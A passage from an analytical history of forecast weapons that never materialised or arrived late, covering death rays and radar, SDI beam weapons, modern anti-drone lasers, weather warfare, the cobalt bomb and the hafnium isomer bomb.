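When Wilkins reported the result, he mentioned that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio reception. This suggested that radio might be able to find a bomber even if it could not harm one. Watson-Watt told the ministry that detection was "still difficult, but less unpromising", and Wilkins did a second calculation. He treated the wings of a metal bomber, about 25 metres across, as an aerial that would pick up radio waves 50 metres long and send some of them back. For a bomber 6 km up and 6 km away, he calculated a returning signal of about a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which ordinary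 receivers of the time could detect. Watson-Watt worried that the answer might be wrong by a factor of ten but thought that "even that would not be fatal".

He could be that relaxed because a receiver needs very little power. A signal of that strength carries less than a ten-billionth of a watt through each square metre, whereas the death ray had to deliver about a thousand watts.

Hugh Dowding, the future fighter commander, provided £10,000 but wanted a demonstration. On 26 February 1935 a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the Daventry transmitter's beam, and Watson-Watt, Wilkins and an official saw reflections on a screen in a van as it passed. By Good Friday 1939, twenty radar stations were operating along the coast, and the main reason for Baldwin's forecast that the bomber would always get through no longer held.

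The first calculation was right about radio transmitters in 1935, but it did not rule out every beam. Nearly all of the 30 million watts would have missed the airman. A beam narrow enough to land entirely on him would have needed little more power than an electric heater uses. Nobody knew how to make a beam like that until the laser appeared in 1960.

### General Keegan's particle beam

In 1977 the trade magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that the Soviet Union was developing a beam of charged particles to destroy American nuclear warheads in flight. The article set out the fears of Major General George Keegan, a former head of US Air Force intelligence, who believed tests were under way at a secret site in Kazakhstan. Weinberger tells the story as a warning about hype. Keegan had taught himself nuclear physics while still in his post to check his theory. In 1978 he told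 CBS television that "time was running out for the United States".

Many physicists doubted Keegan's warning. Critics said at the time that the Soviets were unlikely to have made an advance in basic science completely unknown elsewhere. A beam of charged particles would also tend to spread, because the particles repel each other, and the Earth's magnetic field would bend it. One remedy is to use a laser to create a channel of electrically charged gas for the beam to follow. Ten years after Keegan's warning, American researchers had made this work over 95 metres, but a weapon would have needed a range of more than 1,000 km.

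The site turned out to have nothing to do with lasers, and there had been no breakthrough. Keegan had assumed that the other side was ahead and used a mysterious building as evidence, whereas Allied analysts had missed German nerve agents partly because they assumed that their own side was ahead. According to a Washington Post article quoted by Weinberger, fear of the Kazakh site stimulated American beam research and helped bring about the "Star Wars" programme of 1983. That is plausible, though a programme of that size surely had other causes too.

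### The X-ray laser and the physicists' verdict of 1987

President Reagan started that programme, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative, with a speech on 23 March 1983. He asked scientists for a way to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. Beam weapons were attractive because light can cross 3,000 km in a hundredth of a second. That speed might let a defender hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys.

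Scientists disagreed so sharply about the idea that the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, organised a study. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories. Other members came from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, so this was hardly a panel of outsiders. Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues (1987), in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, compared what each kind of beam had achieved with what missile defence would require:

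| Type of laser | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (hydrogen fluoride) | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | About 100 times |
| Chemical (iodine) | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer (ultraviolet light from short-lived molecules) | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules per pulse | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron (light from electrons passing between magnets) | About 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |

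The hydrogen fluoride laser came closest to the power needed, but its long wavelength required very large mirrors. Beams of neutral particles, which magnetic fields do not bend, needed accelerators with both high current and high voltage. Accelerators with enough current fell short on voltage by a factor of about 100, and those with enough voltage fell short on current by about as much.

The X-ray laser would have used the energy of a nuclear bomb exploding in space to produce a burst of X-rays in the instant before the device destroyed itself. Because a bomb holds so much energy for its weight, planners considered keeping the weapon on the ground and launching it only when an attack began. Bloembergen and colleagues reported that an X-ray laser had worked in a test, but that nobody had shown it could be useful in war. Air stops X-rays, so it could not have attacked anything below about 80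 km. It is one of the few weapons in this history that passed the first step of arrival and got partway through the second, but no country has fielded one.

The physicists said there was too little information to decide whether beam defences were possible, and that even in the best case it would take a decade or more of intensive research to find out. They also thought that an attacker could probably improve its missiles, or attack the defences, more cheaply than a defender could counter those moves.

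Some experts thought this too gloomy. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote a more optimistic 70-page paper, and he, Bloembergen and Patel argued over ten technical points in *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*. But the government's plans were already moving away from beams. According to *Reviewers and authors comment on report*, George Pake, who headed the study's review committee, noted that the missile defence office was now emphasising weapons that hit their targets with a solid object. The office planned to use beams mostly to tell warheads from decoys.

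### What limits a beam weapon

Every beam widens as it travels. The width of the spot it makes is roughly the wavelength multiplied by the distance, divided by the width of the mirror or aerial. Infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, sent from a mirror one metre across, makes a spot about one metre wide at 1,000 km. Radio waves a few metres long would need an aerial thousands of kilometres across to make a spot that small, so radio was a poor choice for a death ray.

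The area of the spot grows with the square of the distance, so with the same mirror, heating a target ten times as far away just as quickly takes 100 times the power. A bigger mirror helps, but Bloembergen and colleagues thought one wider than about eight metres would be too hard to swing quickly from target to target.

Water vapour in the air absorbs some of a laser beam's light, and turbulence distorts the rest. A powerful beam also heats the air it passes through, and the hot air spreads the beam, so adding power makes the spreading worse. Engineers can correct for much of the distortion by constantly bending a flexible mirror. By 1987 they had done this at low power with fewer than 100 small devices bending the mirror, but missile defence would have needed more than 10,000.

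Clouds can completely block a ground-based laser. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that five laser sites in separate weather regions would give a 99.7% chance of at least one having a clear sky, and seven sites a 99.97% chance. At those odds, clouds would block any single site nearly a third of the time. A laser in space avoids the clouds, but it needs its own power supply there, and an enemy can shoot at it.

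The beam must also stay on the same spot long enough to do damage. A neutral particle beam might have needed ten seconds. At 1,000 km, an aiming error of about 0.00006 of a degree moves the spot by a metre. A large attack would also have left very little time for each missile. For an excimer laser, the physicists thought ten shots a second would be desirable.

### The lasers now in service

Weinberger wrote in 2008 that no country had deployed a high-power laser weapon in the three decades since Keegan's scare. American military forecasters kept making predictions about lasers through the 1990s, and Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti later scored some of them. The US Navy demonstrated a laser aboard the USS *Ponce* in the Gulf in November 2014 (Ellis, *Directed-Energy Weapons*, 2015).

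Cheap drones finally gave lasers a practical use. Armies were shooting drones down with scarce and expensive missiles, whereas a laser costs almost nothing to fire. In autumn 2024, Israeli lasers shot down around 40 drones belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* (2026).

Israel's larger laser, Iron Beam, is meant to stop rockets and mortar shells as well as drones, at up to about 10 km. Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026) describes a thermal imager that tracks targets and adaptive optics that correct for disturbed air, as the physicists had called for in 1987. Reports conflict on whether Iron Beam is in service. In 2025 a senior defence official, Amir Baram, announced that it had reached "full operational maturity", and the army received its first system that December. But *Iron Beam delivered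 to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported the following August that this was still the only system delivered and that it was not yet operational. The air force had said in May that it used Iron Beam less in that year's war with Iran because it needed 14 batteries to make a real difference. On either account, Israel had too few systems for Iron Beam to have fully passed the third step.

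The United States is further along in everyday use. In August 2026 an army laser shot down three Mexican drug cartel drones near the Texas border (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). But in February the military accidentally shot down a US government drone with a laser, and deploying another laser system led to a seven-hour closure of airspace near El Paso's airport. *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman 2026) reports plans to use lasers to protect the Florida launch site from drones.

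Ukraine began using a laser called Blysk in early November 2026, and later that month an adviser to the president's office said it had destroyed a jet-powered Russian drone. The laser reaches about 1 km and holds its beam on a fixed point to overheat the parts inside the drone. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) also mentions earlier Israeli and American successes, so Blysk was not the first laser to shoot down a drone in combat. The adviser called the technology "very complex and financially expensive", and bad weather makes it much less effective.

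Britain has not got that far. In November 2025 the manufacturer MBDA won a contract worth about $414 million to equip the Royal Navy with anti-drone lasers by 2027, according to *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA's drone-frying lasers by 2027* (Ruitenberg, 2025). *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an official would not confirm that date. By November 2026 the plan was to install the laser on a destroyer in 2027, according to *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026).

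Lasers became usable weapons largely because they were given a much easier task, shooting down drones at short range. Cook, Stone and Zomer do not give the power of these lasers, but range alone makes a large difference. If the mirror stays the same size, moving a target from 1,000 km to 10 km cuts the power needed by a factor of 10,000, and moving it to 1 km cuts it by a factor of a million. Those reductions are about as large as the shortfalls of 1987. Real anti-drone lasers use smaller mirrors, which offsets some of the reduction, but drones are also softer, slower targets than ballistic missiles.

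### Were the early forecasts right?

Grindell Matthews claimed in 1924 that he already had a death ray. This was almost certainly false, and the development of laser weapons by the 2020s does not make it true. Tesla's claim was a little more accurate, because he was describing a weapon he wanted to build. But he had rejected light in favour of particles, and he expected to hit 10,000 aeroplanes at 200 miles, whereas the lasers that armed forces use hit single drones a few kilometres away.

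A looser forecast, that some kind of beam would one day shoot down aircraft, came true about 90 years after Tesla's announcement. But it had no date, so it would not have helped anyone planning air defences in 1934. Laser weapons have passed the first two steps of arrival and, in small numbers, the third. They have not had the effect that Tesla or the supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative described.

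The sceptics did better, mainly because they were answering narrower questions. In 1935 Watson-Watt asked what a radio transmitter could do to an airman, and the physicists of 1987 asked what existing beams could do to ballistic missiles. Both answers have held up, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that beam weapons would never work. The physicists may even have been too optimistic in thinking that a decade or more of research might show whether beams could stop ballistic missiles. Nearly four decades later, some of the people The Jerusalem Post cites expect lasers that can do this to take another five to ten years, or longer.

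## Weather and earthquake weapons

Designers of beam weapons could never produce enough power. Weather and earthquake weapons seemed to avoid that problem, because storms, ice sheets and faults in the earth's crust already hold enormous amounts of energy, and an attacker would only have to release it. From the late 1940s to the 1970s, some very able scientists thought this would become possible.

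### Langmuir's hurricane and von Neumann's ice age

The idea of weather weapons began with a real discovery. Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing point until something makes them freeze. In 1946 Vincent Schaefer, who worked with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Irving Langmuir at General Electric, found that dry ice would freeze them, and their colleague Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide would too. The ice crystals grow and may fall as snow or rain. Dropping such substances into clouds became known as cloud seeding.

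In October 1947 Langmuir's group and the US armed forces seeded a hurricane that was heading out into the Atlantic. It turned round and struck Georgia. Langmuir was convinced that the seeding had caused this, and in 1950 he said that weather control could be as powerful a weapon as the atomic bomb. Meteorologists later concluded that the hurricane had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it. One storm could not have settled the question anyway, since nobody knew where it would have gone without seeding.

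In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote that people could not change the sun's output but might change how much of its energy the earth retains. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the upper air for about three years. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, the world might have cooled by six degrees Fahrenheit. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He thought people could warm a region by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. He thought the main difficulty was predicting the results, but that scientists would soon be able to do so. He expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, and thought the same techniques would allow "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

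Salon (2013) reports that by 1960 NATO's scientific advisers were debating whether hydrogen bombs could trigger natural catastrophes. According to the historian Jacob Hamblin, cited in the history of science magazine Distillations, NATO saw the 1960 Chilean earthquake as an example of the destruction a well-placed bomb might cause.

### MacDonald's list of 1968

Gordon MacDonald, an American geophysicist who sat on President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, wrote the most detailed forecast of environmental war. *How to Wreck the Environment* (MacDonald, 1968), his chapter in the collection *Unless Peace Comes*, looked ten to fifty years ahead, to 2018 at the latest.

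MacDonald first rejected some popular ideas. Senator Estes Kefauver, a vice-presidential candidate in 1956, had warned that a hydrogen bomb could tilt the earth's axis by ten degrees. MacDonald and a colleague had calculated that even a 100-megaton bomb would shift it by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, because the earth's bulge at the equator keeps it steady. He also thought colouring the ice was unrealistic. A layer of colouring a thousandth of a millimetre thick, over a square 1,000 km on each side, would weigh a million tons or more, and fresh snow would cover it.

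MacDonald called this sort of thing brute force, and his figures show why it was unlikely to work on the weather. A thunderstorm involves about as much energy as 500,000 tons of explosive, and a moderate Atlantic hurricane may draw over 1,000 megatons from the sea. He therefore looked for instabilities, where nature has stored energy that a small push would release. Cloud droplets below freezing point were the best example. They give off heat as they freeze, the warmed air rises and draws in more moist air, and the cloud grows on energy that the pilot did not supply. MacDonald's key assumption was that much larger systems would respond in a similar way:

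| Scheme MacDonald thought possible | Idea | Position by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drought in another country | Seed clouds upwind for years | Nobody had demonstrated it |
| Steered hurricanes | Seed the storm and reduce the heat it draws from the sea | Nobody had steered one |
| Earthquakes and tidal waves | Use small explosions to set off a large fault or an undersea landslide | People had caused earthquakes by accident, but no large one on demand |
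| A new ice age | Melt the base of the Antarctic ice so that it slides into the sea | Nobody had tried |
| A hole in the ozone layer over an enemy | Destroy ozone with chemicals or radiation | Industrial chemicals had made one over Antarctica by accident |
| Impaired brains | Time lightning strokes to strengthen natural electrical waves | Nobody had demonstrated it |

The ice scheme relied on an unproven theory and an arithmetic mistake. MacDonald wrote that one megaton would melt about 100 million tons of ice. Melting a ton takes about 334 million joules, and a megaton is about 4.2 million billion joules, so the right figure is about 12.5 million tons. Spread evenly under the whole ice sheet, 100 megatons would melt less than a tenth of a millimetre of ice, not the millimetre he gave. He thought even less energy would start the ice moving if released in the right place, but he could not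 say where that was.

He admitted the lightning scheme was far-fetched, but he thought technology for manipulating behaviour through the environment would "very probably develop within the next few decades".

MacDonald was more cautious about open war, where he thought these weapons were highly unlikely to be attractive soon. He expected rainmaking to eventually be of limited use to field commanders. He mainly feared a secret war, in which a country might suffer years of drought without suspecting an enemy, because weather varies so much. This part of his forecast is almost impossible to check, because if such a war had worked as he described, its victims would not know about it.

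The book came out in July 1968, three months after a shorter version of the chapter appeared in *New Scientist*, according to All Our Yesterdays' *July 22, 1968*. By then American aircrews had been trying to make rain over Laos for more than a year.

### Rainmaking over Southeast Asia, 1967 to 1972

North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south through Laos along the Ho Chi Minh trail, much of it unpaved. The United States planned to lengthen the rainy season by seeding clouds, so that roads stayed soft, hillsides slid and rivers washed out the crossings. Medic in the Green Time's *Operation Popeye* (2015) recounts that the columnist Jack Anderson exposed the programme in March 1971 and that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, dismissed the story. In January 1974 Laird wrote to the Senate that seeding had taken place over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968, and that he had only just been told.

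Two months later, the Pentagon gave its own account at a secret hearing, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Weather Modification* (1974). In a trial in October 1966, crews carried out 56 seedings, and more than 85% of the clouds reacted favourably. The full programme ran from 20 March 1967 to 5 July 1972. It involved 2,602 flights and 47,409 seeding cartridges, and cost about $3.6 million a year.

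The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas. It had too few weather stations on the ground to measure the increase, so it based its estimate on theory, the number of cartridges and the properties of the air. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster, who gave the briefing, believed the extra rain had helped slow supplies, but he called the results "certainly limited and unverifiable".

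His figures for June 1971 show why. Crews judged 1,275 of that month's 1,391 cartridges successful, but they were assessing their own work on clouds they had picked as suitable. They could usually seed every suitable cloud in an area, which left none for comparison. Sensors in eastern Laos had counted over 9,000 enemy supply movements a week at the beginning of April and fewer than 900 by the end of June, but the monsoon arrives in those months anyway. Two of the sharpest weekly drops came in June, one during the heaviest seeding and the other during a typhoon. Soyster also said that annual rainfall naturally varied by more than the programme could change it.

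Senator Claiborne Pell, who chaired the hearing, compared the programme to an elephant that had laboured and produced a mouse. Dennis Doolin, the senior Pentagon witness, agreed with that view of the results. The meteorologist Thomas Malone had already told the senators in January that secrecy might be protecting exaggerated claims. If a modest increase in rain counts, rainmaking had passed the first three steps of arrival, but nobody could show that it had passed the fourth.

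### Why a small push was not enough

A small disturbance in the atmosphere can grow into a large one, but so can countless natural disturbances, and together they make the weather unpredictable beyond a couple of weeks. To use this instability, an attacker would have to know what the weather would have done otherwise and what each possible push would change. MacDonald and von Neumann expected better computers and measurements to solve the problem. The Pentagon spent over $3 million a year on climate simulations under a project called Nile Blue, which it justified partly by claiming that rival powers could alter the American climate, according to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*. Computers and satellites did improve enormously, which made forecasts better but did not let anyone choose the weather.

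Control was just as difficult. The instabilities that people could trigger were small. Soyster said that a seeded storm in Laos normally lasted about half an hour, and that in nearly perfect conditions the effects might last six hours and cover an area 20 miles across. Hurricanes had no comparable trigger. American researchers seeded four between 1961 and 1971 to try to weaken them, and at first thought they had some success. They later found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work well, and that unseeded hurricanes often go through the same changes as the seeded ones had.

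For earthquakes, MacDonald had evidence that underground nuclear tests released some local strain and that pumping water underground near Denver had set off small tremors. But triggering a chosen fault from a distance would require a detailed map of the strain in the rock, which nobody had. In 1971 the United States exploded a bomb of nearly five megatons under Amchitka, an Alaskan island in a major earthquake zone, and caused only minor aftershocks.

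The third problem was proving that anything had worked. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1968, more than twenty years after Schaefer's discovery, a senator still listed the lack of conclusive results on cloud seeding among the field's failures. Researchers did not show that seeding had produced snow until 2017, when a team in Idaho used radar to follow seeded clouds closely. The irregularity of the weather, which MacDonald thought would hide an attack from its victim, would also make the results hard for the attacker to detect, so a government could pay for years of secret attempts to cause drought without knowing whether any had worked.

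Despite these difficulties, Westing (1984) kept the assumption as a definition, writing in *Environmental Warfare* that the most useful methods "would be" those in which a modest trigger released much more destructive energy. That is true, but it doesn't show that such methods exist.

### The 1977 treaty

In July 1973 the US Senate voted 82 to 10 for a treaty that would ban all use of environmental modification as a weapon, and research towards it. The Environmental Modification Convention, which countries began to sign in May 1977, bans only hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and does not ban research. An understanding attached to it defines widespread as several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting as months or about a season. Most single storms seeded in Laos would probably have fallen below those limits, though six rainy seasons of seeding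 might not have.

At the 1974 hearings, MacDonald argued that countries should agree to ban the techniques before they existed. Pierre St. Amand, a scientist at a US Navy laboratory that worked on cloud seeding, wanted to keep battlefield uses legal and doubted that anyone could detect small violations. But he did not think the larger weapons were close. He said of a plan to ruin an enemy's harvests by changing the climate, "First we would have to be able to do it and we now cannot."

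The physics explains the absence of these weapons much better than the treaty does. The United States stopped its rainmaking five years before anyone signed. The treaty also allows peaceful uses, and von Neumann had argued that nobody could separate the useful techniques from the harmful ones. A country that could steer a hurricane towards an enemy could also steer one away from its own coast, which would be legal and very valuable, and none has done so. Thangam likewise says MacDonald was wrong because he overestimated technology. The Soviet germ programme shows how little a treaty without inspections may achieve when a government badly wants a weapon.

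This argument is weaker for the schemes that needed nuclear explosions, since nobody had a peaceful reason to learn how to make ice sheets slide or create tidal waves. But a country with enough bombs to try these schemes could attack its enemy directly and far more reliably. The treaty may also have discouraged some military research, though it seems unlikely that this research would have solved a problem that civilian meteorologists could not.

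### What Thomas Malone got right

Malone made his own forecasts in *Toward the Year 2018*, another collection published in 1968. According to Bunk's *The 1968 Book That Tried to Predict the World of 2018*, he wrote about hurricanes as weapons and expected that people could suppress lightning, most likely by the late 1980s. Neither forecast came true. MacDonald wrote the same book's chapter on space, and his forecasts there were more accurate than his forecasts about weather. He largely dismissed manned travel between planets and expected weather and communications satellites to stay useful after the Apollo missions had served their political purpose.

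Malone also wondered whether rising levels of carbon dioxide would unintentionally change the climate on a large scale. This came much closer to what happened, although he raised it only as a possibility. It was also easier to get right than the forecast of a hurricane weapon. Carbon dioxide was already building up, von Neumann and MacDonald had both mentioned its warming effect, and nobody had to find a trigger, aim the result at an enemy or keep it away from their own country. Malone thought the problem might require an international body with "policing powers", which he hoped would be "as nonpolitical as possible".

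## The cobalt bomb and the hafnium bomb

Nobody has made a hurricane weapon because nobody knows how to steer a hurricane. Experts knew roughly how to make some other forecast weapons, but no armed force wanted them enough to build them. The clearest case is the cobalt bomb, which Leo Szilard warned about in 1950. The Pentagon did want a hafnium bomb in the early 2000s, but the physical effect it depended on probably doesn't exist.

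### Radioactive dust

In May 1941, Arthur Compton advised the American government that atomic bombs were unlikely before 1945. He also listed two other military uses of fission, which were powering submarines and producing radioactive material for aircraft to scatter over enemy territory. The second is an example of a radiological weapon, which harms people by radiation without a nuclear explosion.

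The United States and the Soviet Union both developed and tested radiological weapons after the war, but both had decided to stop by the late 1950s. Luxembourg Forum's *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons* calls this outcome "by no means preordained". Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter have tried to explain it in research that The MIT Press Reader's *Death Dust* introduces. Their later book adds programmes in Britain and Iraq and a more ambiguous one in Egypt, according to Stanford University Press' *Introduction for Death Dust*. Akhtar (2024), reviewing the book in *Death dust*, says infighting between government organisations was a significant reason the programmes did not get further.

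The material was also hard to store. Anything radioactive enough to kill quickly tends to decay quickly, so a stockpile loses its strength while endangering the people who guard it. Once an air force could destroy a city with a single hydrogen bomb, a slower radiological weapon added little. Radiological weapons passed the first two steps of arrival, but there is no public evidence that any state fielded them.

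### Szilard's warning

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Szilard and three other scientists discussed the bomb on American radio. *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) contains the transcript. Hans Bethe feared that the neutrons from many hydrogen bombs would fill the air with radioactive carbon for thousands of years. Szilard thought this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs. He was more worried about a bomb deliberately designed so that its neutrons made another element dangerously radioactive.

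Szilard had worked out what it would take to kill everyone on earth this way. The version that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed that April gives his calculation in a footnote, with radioactive cobalt as the example. He assumed that the dust would settle evenly over the earth's surface. Each person would then receive a dose of around 10,000 roentgens over several years. A tenth of that would kill if received all at once, though he allowed that a slow dose has to be larger. He calculated that the bombs would have to burn about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. Much of the fuel might fail to burn, so he also considered 10,000 tons, which he thought a country like the United States could accumulate in ten years without much strain.

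Szilard was not proposing that anyone build the bomb. He imagined the Soviet Union losing a long war and threatening to kill everybody unless its enemies halted. He didn't know whether a government would carry out such a threat, but he asked who would risk ignoring it. Poisoning only one country seemed harder, because the attacker would have to rely on winds that nobody understood well enough. Harrison Brown, one of the other speakers, remarked that it would be easier to kill all the people in the world than just some of them, and Szilard agreed.

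David Lilienthal, who had just retired as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, accused the four of belonging to a "new cult of doom" and of giving the Russians ideas. Szilard answered that Lilienthal had called their statements frightening, not untrue. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that kinder critics thought Szilard and Brown had confused the worst possibilities of the future with the present. The physicist Robert Bacher wrote in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950) that some of the warnings in circulation described real physical possibilities but were too improbable to take seriously for the moment.

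James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, then checked the idea in more detail. According to *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, a newspaper article about his findings, he thought a bomb might kill almost everyone but doubted it could kill everyone. He estimated that it would take five or ten years of work and cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion, two to twenty times as much as the first atomic bombs. He saw no immediate danger.

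Arnold's doubt seems right, because the weakest part of Szilard's calculation was the assumption that the dust would settle evenly. Fallout comes down in patches, so some regions would receive much less than the average, and people in shelters would receive less still. Szilard's calculation is more convincing as an estimate of the average dose than as proof that nobody would survive. But the physics was sound, and he reached this result before anyone had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb.

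### Why armed forces had little use for it

A cobalt bomb would serve most military purposes worse than an ordinary hydrogen bomb. In the first hour after an explosion, fallout from an ordinary hydrogen bomb is thousands of times more intense than cobalt fallout from a bomb of the same size. The two are about equal after six months, and the cobalt fallout is then more intense for decades. A general who chose cobalt would therefore give up deadliness during the war for contamination that lasted long after it, possibly on land his own side hoped to occupy.

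In *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?*, Geist (2016) identifies one possible advantage of a cobalt bomb, which is that it might force an enemy to abandon territory while killing relatively few people immediately. But the attacker would have to predict where the contamination would land, which Geist considers forbiddingly difficult. In 1950, Szilard had said much the same about the winds.

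Szilard also expected the temptation to build a cobalt bomb to be greatest if hydrogen bombs proved too heavy to deliver to a target. Within a few years hydrogen bombs were light enough for aircraft and then missiles, which removed that motive. The superpowers did come to threaten each other with destruction, roughly as he had foreseen, but with ordinary hydrogen bombs.

The closest any country is publicly known to have come to a cobalt bomb was a British test in Australia in 1957. The scientists put a little cobalt in a small atomic bomb to measure the explosion. The method didn't work well, and they did not repeat it.

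### Is Russia building one?

A classified Russian slide that leaked in November 2015 showed a nuclear-powered underwater drone, carrying a nuclear warhead, that would create "zones of extensive radiological contamination". Commentators in Russia and the West suggested that the warhead might be a cobalt bomb. Geist concluded that the drone was probably a real project but that the Kremlin was probably not pursuing a cobalt bomb, because its planners could not be very confident where an underwater explosion would spread the contamination.

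Geist was right about the drone. President Putin announced it in 2018, and it is now called Poseidon. Nilsen reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) that the *Khabarovsk*, the first of a class of submarines designed to carry it, went to sea on 17 August 2026. The navy originally expected the submarine to be in service in 2020. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons, each 24 metres long with a stated range of 10,000 km. In October 2025 Putin claimed a successful test in which the drone's reactor ran for a time. Specialists expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty by the end of the 2020s, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026), so the weapon has not clearly passed the third step.

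There is still no public evidence of cobalt in Poseidon's warhead. The leaked slide put the warhead's yield at many tens of megatons, whereas The Moscow Times' *Russia's 'Doomsday Drone' Prepares for Testing* (2020) put it at up to two. A two-megaton explosion in a harbour would contaminate a good deal of coast even without cobalt. An expert quoted by Nilsen's newspaper regards Poseidon as mainly a psychological weapon, so the rumour may be useful to Russia even if it is false.

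### The dental X-ray experiment

The hafnium bomb would have used a nuclear isomer, a nucleus that holds extra energy and usually releases it slowly as gamma rays. A gram of one hafnium isomer holds about as much energy as 300 kg of TNT and takes 31 years to release half of it. A bomb would have to release that energy almost at once.

In the summer of 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, aimed X-rays from a used dental machine at a sample of the isomer. He reported that the isomer released its energy slightly faster than normal. According to Weinberger, who later wrote a book about the affair, the result attracted attention within months of its publication in 1999. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot military research, eventually set up a programme to develop the idea.

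Other physicists could not find the effect. One team used much more intense X-rays from a particle accelerator in 2001 and saw nothing, then saw nothing again in a further experiment published in 2003. Collins's side objected that these experiments used a broad mixture of X-ray energies, and his group went on to publish more positive results with finely tuned beams. Supporters say that a later test for DARPA succeeded, but the agency restricted the report. In October 2008 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed the evidence and found the positive results statistically marginal and inconsistent, and no independent group had confirmed any of them.

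A chain reaction in hafnium was also unlikely on theoretical grounds. Neutrons carry the chain reaction in uranium, but a hafnium nucleus releases gamma rays, which were very unlikely to produce the kind of X-ray that was supposed to trigger the next nucleus. So even if Collins had been right that X-rays could trigger hafnium, he would have been a long way from a bomb.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, examined the idea in 1997, before Collins's experiment, and advised against pursuing it. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, also raised scientific and technical objections. Even an internal review sponsored by DARPA expressed grave doubts about the experiments. Congress eventually ended the funding.

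The weapon might have been too expensive anyway. Weinberger puts the price of the isomer at $1 billion a gram, so enough to match the energy in one ton of TNT would cost about $3 billion. Some researchers expected to make it more cheaply, but the price would have had to fall enormously for the isomer to compete with any existing explosive.

### The argument from technological surprise

DARPA acknowledged the criticism but said that the danger of "technological surprise" justified the work. The argument is roughly that the experiment is probably wrong, but if it is right, it could lead to a new weapon of mass destruction, which an enemy might build first. Research is therefore worth paying for even when the chance of success is small.

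In 2002, the Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List added a historical comparison, stating that "less than 6 years" had passed between the first publication on fission, in January 1939, and the use of atomic bombs in August 1945. The true interval is a little over six and a half years. The comparison has worse problems, including selection bias, since it leaves out all the surprising results that led nowhere.

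The more important difference is that physicists in several countries confirmed fission within weeks, while nobody outside the original work had reproduced Collins's result in nearly ten years. The fission experiments needed only fairly ordinary equipment, and the bursts of energy were too large to mistake for noise.

The argument from surprise can be reasonable. Szilard used a similar argument in 1939 to call for precautions against a chain reaction, to which Fermi gave a ten per cent chance, but Szilard also tested within weeks for the neutrons such a reaction would need. Weinberger thinks it was reasonable for the Pentagon to explore hafnium at first, since a military cannot always wait for scientists to agree. She criticises DARPA for not paying an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment, and for funding only experimenters who had been involved in it. The programme also ignored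 other isomers and other methods, so it offered little protection against an enemy working on one of those.

An example with invented numbers shows how useful a replication can be. It takes Fermi's ten per cent as the chance that a claimed effect is real, and assumes that a competent independent laboratory would find a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly report a false one 5% of the time. If the first laboratory to try finds the effect, the chance that it is real rises to about 64%. If two laboratories try and both fail, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Two experiments can therefore distinguish a claim that deserves a large programme from one that deserves almost nothing, and would probably cost far less than the programme.

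A failed replication can be misleading, for example if the second group uses the wrong X-rays, as Collins's supporters said had happened. Scientists also overlooked fission for years, but they were not looking for it, and it was easy to find once they were.

### Antimatter and mind control

When antimatter meets ordinary matter, both turn into energy. Half a gram of antimatter would release somewhat more energy than the Hiroshima bomb. Weinberger cites a 2004 newspaper report that the US Air Force had done at least exploratory work on military uses, including bombs that would leave no fallout. Physicists routinely make and destroy small amounts of antimatter, so the effect is not in doubt. But nobody has a feasible way to make or store enough for a weapon, or knows when one might appear.

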